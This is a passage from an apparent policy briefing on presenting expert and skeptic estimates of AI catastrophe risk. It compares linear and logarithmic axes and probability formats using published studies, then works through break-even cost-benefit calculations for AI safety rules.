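The briefing uses a table instead of a graph because no single axis shows these estimates well. Equal distances represent equal differences in probability on an ordinary axis but equal ratios on a logarithmic one, where the step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the step from 1% to 10%. Suppose each axis is 12 centimeters long, with the ordinary one running from 0% to 100% and the logarithmic one from 0.0001% to 100%.

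| | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of skeptics' median from the left end | 0.14 mm | 62 mm |
| Distance of concerned group's median from the left end | 24 mm | 106 mm |
| Width of skeptics' range | 2.4 mm | 86 mm |
| Width of concerned group's range | 63 mm | 27 mm |

On the linear axis, the skeptics' median is practically at zero, and they seem to agree with one another much more than the concerned participants do. On the logarithmic axis, the skeptics seem far more divided. Both charts are accurate, but an official could draw opposite conclusions from them about how much the skeptics agree.

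A logarithmic axis also makes large differences in risk look small. The steps from 0.0001% to 0.001% and from 2% to 20% are both 2 centimeters wide, though the second adds 20,000 times as many expected deaths. The axis has no place for 0%, so the analyst has to leave out answers of 0% or replace them with an invented number.

#### How readers misread logarithmic axes

In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 Americans a graph of the country's total COVID-19 deaths, with an ordinary axis for about half of them and a logarithmic axis for the rest (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They asked whether deaths had increased more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. About 84% answered correctly with the ordinary axis and 41% with the logarithmic one, according to the results quoted in Mother Jones'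 *Chart Trivia* (2020). Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the logarithmic curve probably misled many readers, because it flattens even while the weekly number of deaths is rising.

Some people may have remembered the answer from the news, so the researchers asked a similar question about an invented disease. The gap was even wider, with regression results implying that about 92% answered correctly with the ordinary axis and about 10% with the logarithmic one.

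Readers of the logarithmic graph also made worse predictions. On average they expected 71,250 total deaths a week later, compared with 63,429 for the other group. The actual total was 54,256.

Romano and colleagues conclude that the choice of axis changes policy preferences too, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In a simple comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the graphs, and the axis affects that understanding. They also cite a Canadian study in which the axis had no effect on respondents.

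Even experts often misread graphs with logarithmic axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly read graphs where both axes were logarithmic.

People misread logarithmic axes partly because of the small marks between the main labels. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, another experiment on graphs of growth, people read these marks as if the axis were linear. On a graph of AI risk, a reader might take the point halfway between 1% and 10% for 5.5%, when it is about 3.2%. The logarithmic axis did help people compare how fast two curves would grow in the future, a task that about 40% of readers got wrong with the linear axis. But this is little help on a graph of forecasters' estimates at one moment.

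Readers may also distrust a logarithmic axis. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) tested displays of a person's chance of dying from the disease. In their interviews, 21 of 29 people, including health professionals, found a logarithmic scale confusing or unfair. One complained, "The 12% has been manipulated to look higher!" People were happier with a linear axis that stopped well short of 100%, as long as the designers explained the cutoff. A shortened axis doesn't solve the problem for AI, though, because even if it stopped at 25%, the skeptics' median would be only about half a millimeter from zero.

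If an analyst needs a logarithmic axis, it should be labeled with familiar numbers. Sutherland and colleagues tested this with risk matrices, which are grids that plot a hazard's likelihood against its severity. They based theirs on Britain's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood category is five times as probable as the one below. In an experiment with 1,273 members of the British public, one group saw the categories labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. On 18 questions comparing risks, the first group scored 7.6 on average and the second scored 10.4.

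The improvement remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. A graph of AI estimates could similarly print "0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%" instead of powers of ten. The matrix is a poor choice for these estimates because its lowest category covers everything below 0.2%, so the skeptics' median would fall in the same box as a risk of 1 in a billion.

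### Writing very small probabilities

People often write small probabilities as "1 in X". In that format, the skeptics' median would be about 1 in 830 and the concerned group's 1 in 5. The larger number means the smaller risk, which confuses people. Sutherland and colleagues cite research in which more people misidentified the greater of two risks when they saw "1 in X" than when both risks had the same denominator. They used "1 in X" in their first experiment and dropped it for the second. The Institute of Medicine committee also cited evidence that percentages and frequencies make comparisons easier.

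The "1 in X" format may also make a risk feel larger. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* suggests that the "1" leads people to imagine a single victim, which affects them more than a percentage does. This is plausible for a disease, but for human extinction the "1" would have to stand for a whole world, and it is less clear what readers would imagine.

Freeman and colleagues compared percentages with frequencies such as "120 in 1,000" in a study of 700 people in Britain. When people saw only the number, they rated the risk higher when it was given as a frequency, at every level from 0.1% to 20%. The researchers recommend relying mainly on percentages and adding a count out of 10,000 for balance.

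The briefing follows this advice but counts chances in a million, because the lowest estimate from a skeptic, 1 in a million, would be 0.01 in 10,000. Counts are less natural here than in medicine, where a doctor can point to 10,000 patients. There is only one future, so the count is only another way of writing the percentage.

Graphs of frequencies should show the whole group. The Institute of Medicine committee described an experiment on serious gum disease in which people became more averse to the risk when a bar graph showed only the patients with the disease and gave the total of 5,000 in the legend. The effect was smaller when the graph showed all 5,000.

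Another result from Freeman and colleagues may matter more than any of these choices. When they gave some people risk figures that didn't fit the person described, people rated a 0.1% risk of death for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old. The description outweighed a 200-fold difference in the numbers, which is slightly larger than the gap between the two groups' medians on AI. A vivid story about an AI disaster, or a reassuring one about past technologies, could therefore affect a minister more than the estimate next to it, so the briefing gives each side's case about the same space.

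### From the estimates to a choice

An official doesn't have to decide which group is right if both estimates support the same action. The break-even probability shows whether they do:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $10 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion:

$10 billion / (10% × $10 trillion) = 1%

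The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. The skeptics' median is below that and the concerned group's is far above it, so the answer depends on which group's estimate policymakers use. If the rule costs only $0.5 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.05%, and the rule is worth its cost by either median. Some skeptics would still object, since their lowest estimate was 0.0001%.

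By the same figures, removing 10% of the risk is worth $1.2 billion at the skeptics' median and $200 billion at the concerned group's. At those medians, both groups would support a rule that does this for less than $1.2 billion and reject one that costs more than $200 billion, so the official has to choose between their estimates only when the cost falls in between.

The analyst can put the result at the top of the briefing: "If this rule removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. The median skeptic's estimate is below 1%, and the median concerned participant's is above it."

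#### How much of the risk does the rule remove?

The 10% in this calculation is as uncertain as the risk itself. Nobody has watched a safety rule prevent an AI catastrophe, so the figure is one more judgment, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even if the rule costs $10 billion | Break-even if the rule costs $0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33% | 0.017% |
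| 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 5% |

If the rule removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the median skeptic's estimate no longer justifies even the cheap version. If it removes 0.1%, the expensive version breaks even only if catastrophe is certain. And if the rule makes catastrophe more likely, as some critics of AI restrictions expect, no probability of catastrophe can justify it. The analyst should show the official a table like this one instead of a single threshold.

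The two groups may also disagree about the share of the risk that a policy would remove. For example, a rule might prevent half of all extinctions caused by people misusing AI. The skeptics' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.03% through misuse and 0.02% through an AI acting intentionally, so the rule would remove about 30% of their combined risk. The concerned group's medians were 0.5% and 12%, so it would remove only about 2% of theirs. The rule would cut the risk by 0.015 percentage points for the skeptics and 0.25 for the concerned group, about a 17-fold difference. The groups' overall medians differ about 170-fold, so an analyst who applied the same 10% reduction to both would exaggerate how much they disagree about this rule.

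#### How large is the loss?

The invented loss of $10 trillion is much too small for the event in the briefing. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, and an unrecoverable collapse would destroy nearly all of that every year. Counting only one year's output, rounded down to $100 trillion, lowers the break-even probability for the $10 billion rule from 1% to 0.1%. That is just below the skeptics' median, so both groups would now favor the rule.

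Larger losses lower the break-even probability further. If the analyst values 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the rule breaks even at about 1 in 800,000. Counting future generations as well could make almost any probability above zero justify almost any cost. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because a mugger could use the same reasoning to get your wallet by promising an enormous reward that you can't completely rule out.

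This is a serious objection to using the formula for extinction. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 800,000 from one of 1 in 8 million, so a decision that depends on the difference rests on false precision. Very large losses also magnify any tiny risk that the rule creates. If the rule had a 1 in 8 million chance of causing the catastrophe, perhaps by driving AI development to a less careful country, the expected loss would be $10 billion, as much as the rule costs.

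One partial solution is to replace extinction in the analysis with a smaller disaster whose losses people can estimate, and to use the probability of that disaster. If reducing that risk is enough to justify a rule's cost, the official doesn't need to put a value on the end of humanity. But this method would undervalue a rule that does little except prevent extinction.

The official can also compare AI rules with one another. The probability of catastrophe and the loss are the same for every rule aimed at the same catastrophe, so the official can rank the rules by the share of the risk each removes per dollar. A $2 billion rule that removes 4% of the risk removes twice as much per dollar as a $10 billion rule that removes 10%, whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.12% or 20%. An official with a fixed budget for AI safety can therefore choose between rules without first settling how likely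 the catastrophe is. The comparison works only if the groups roughly agree on what share of the risk each rule removes, and it can't show whether either rule is worth its cost.
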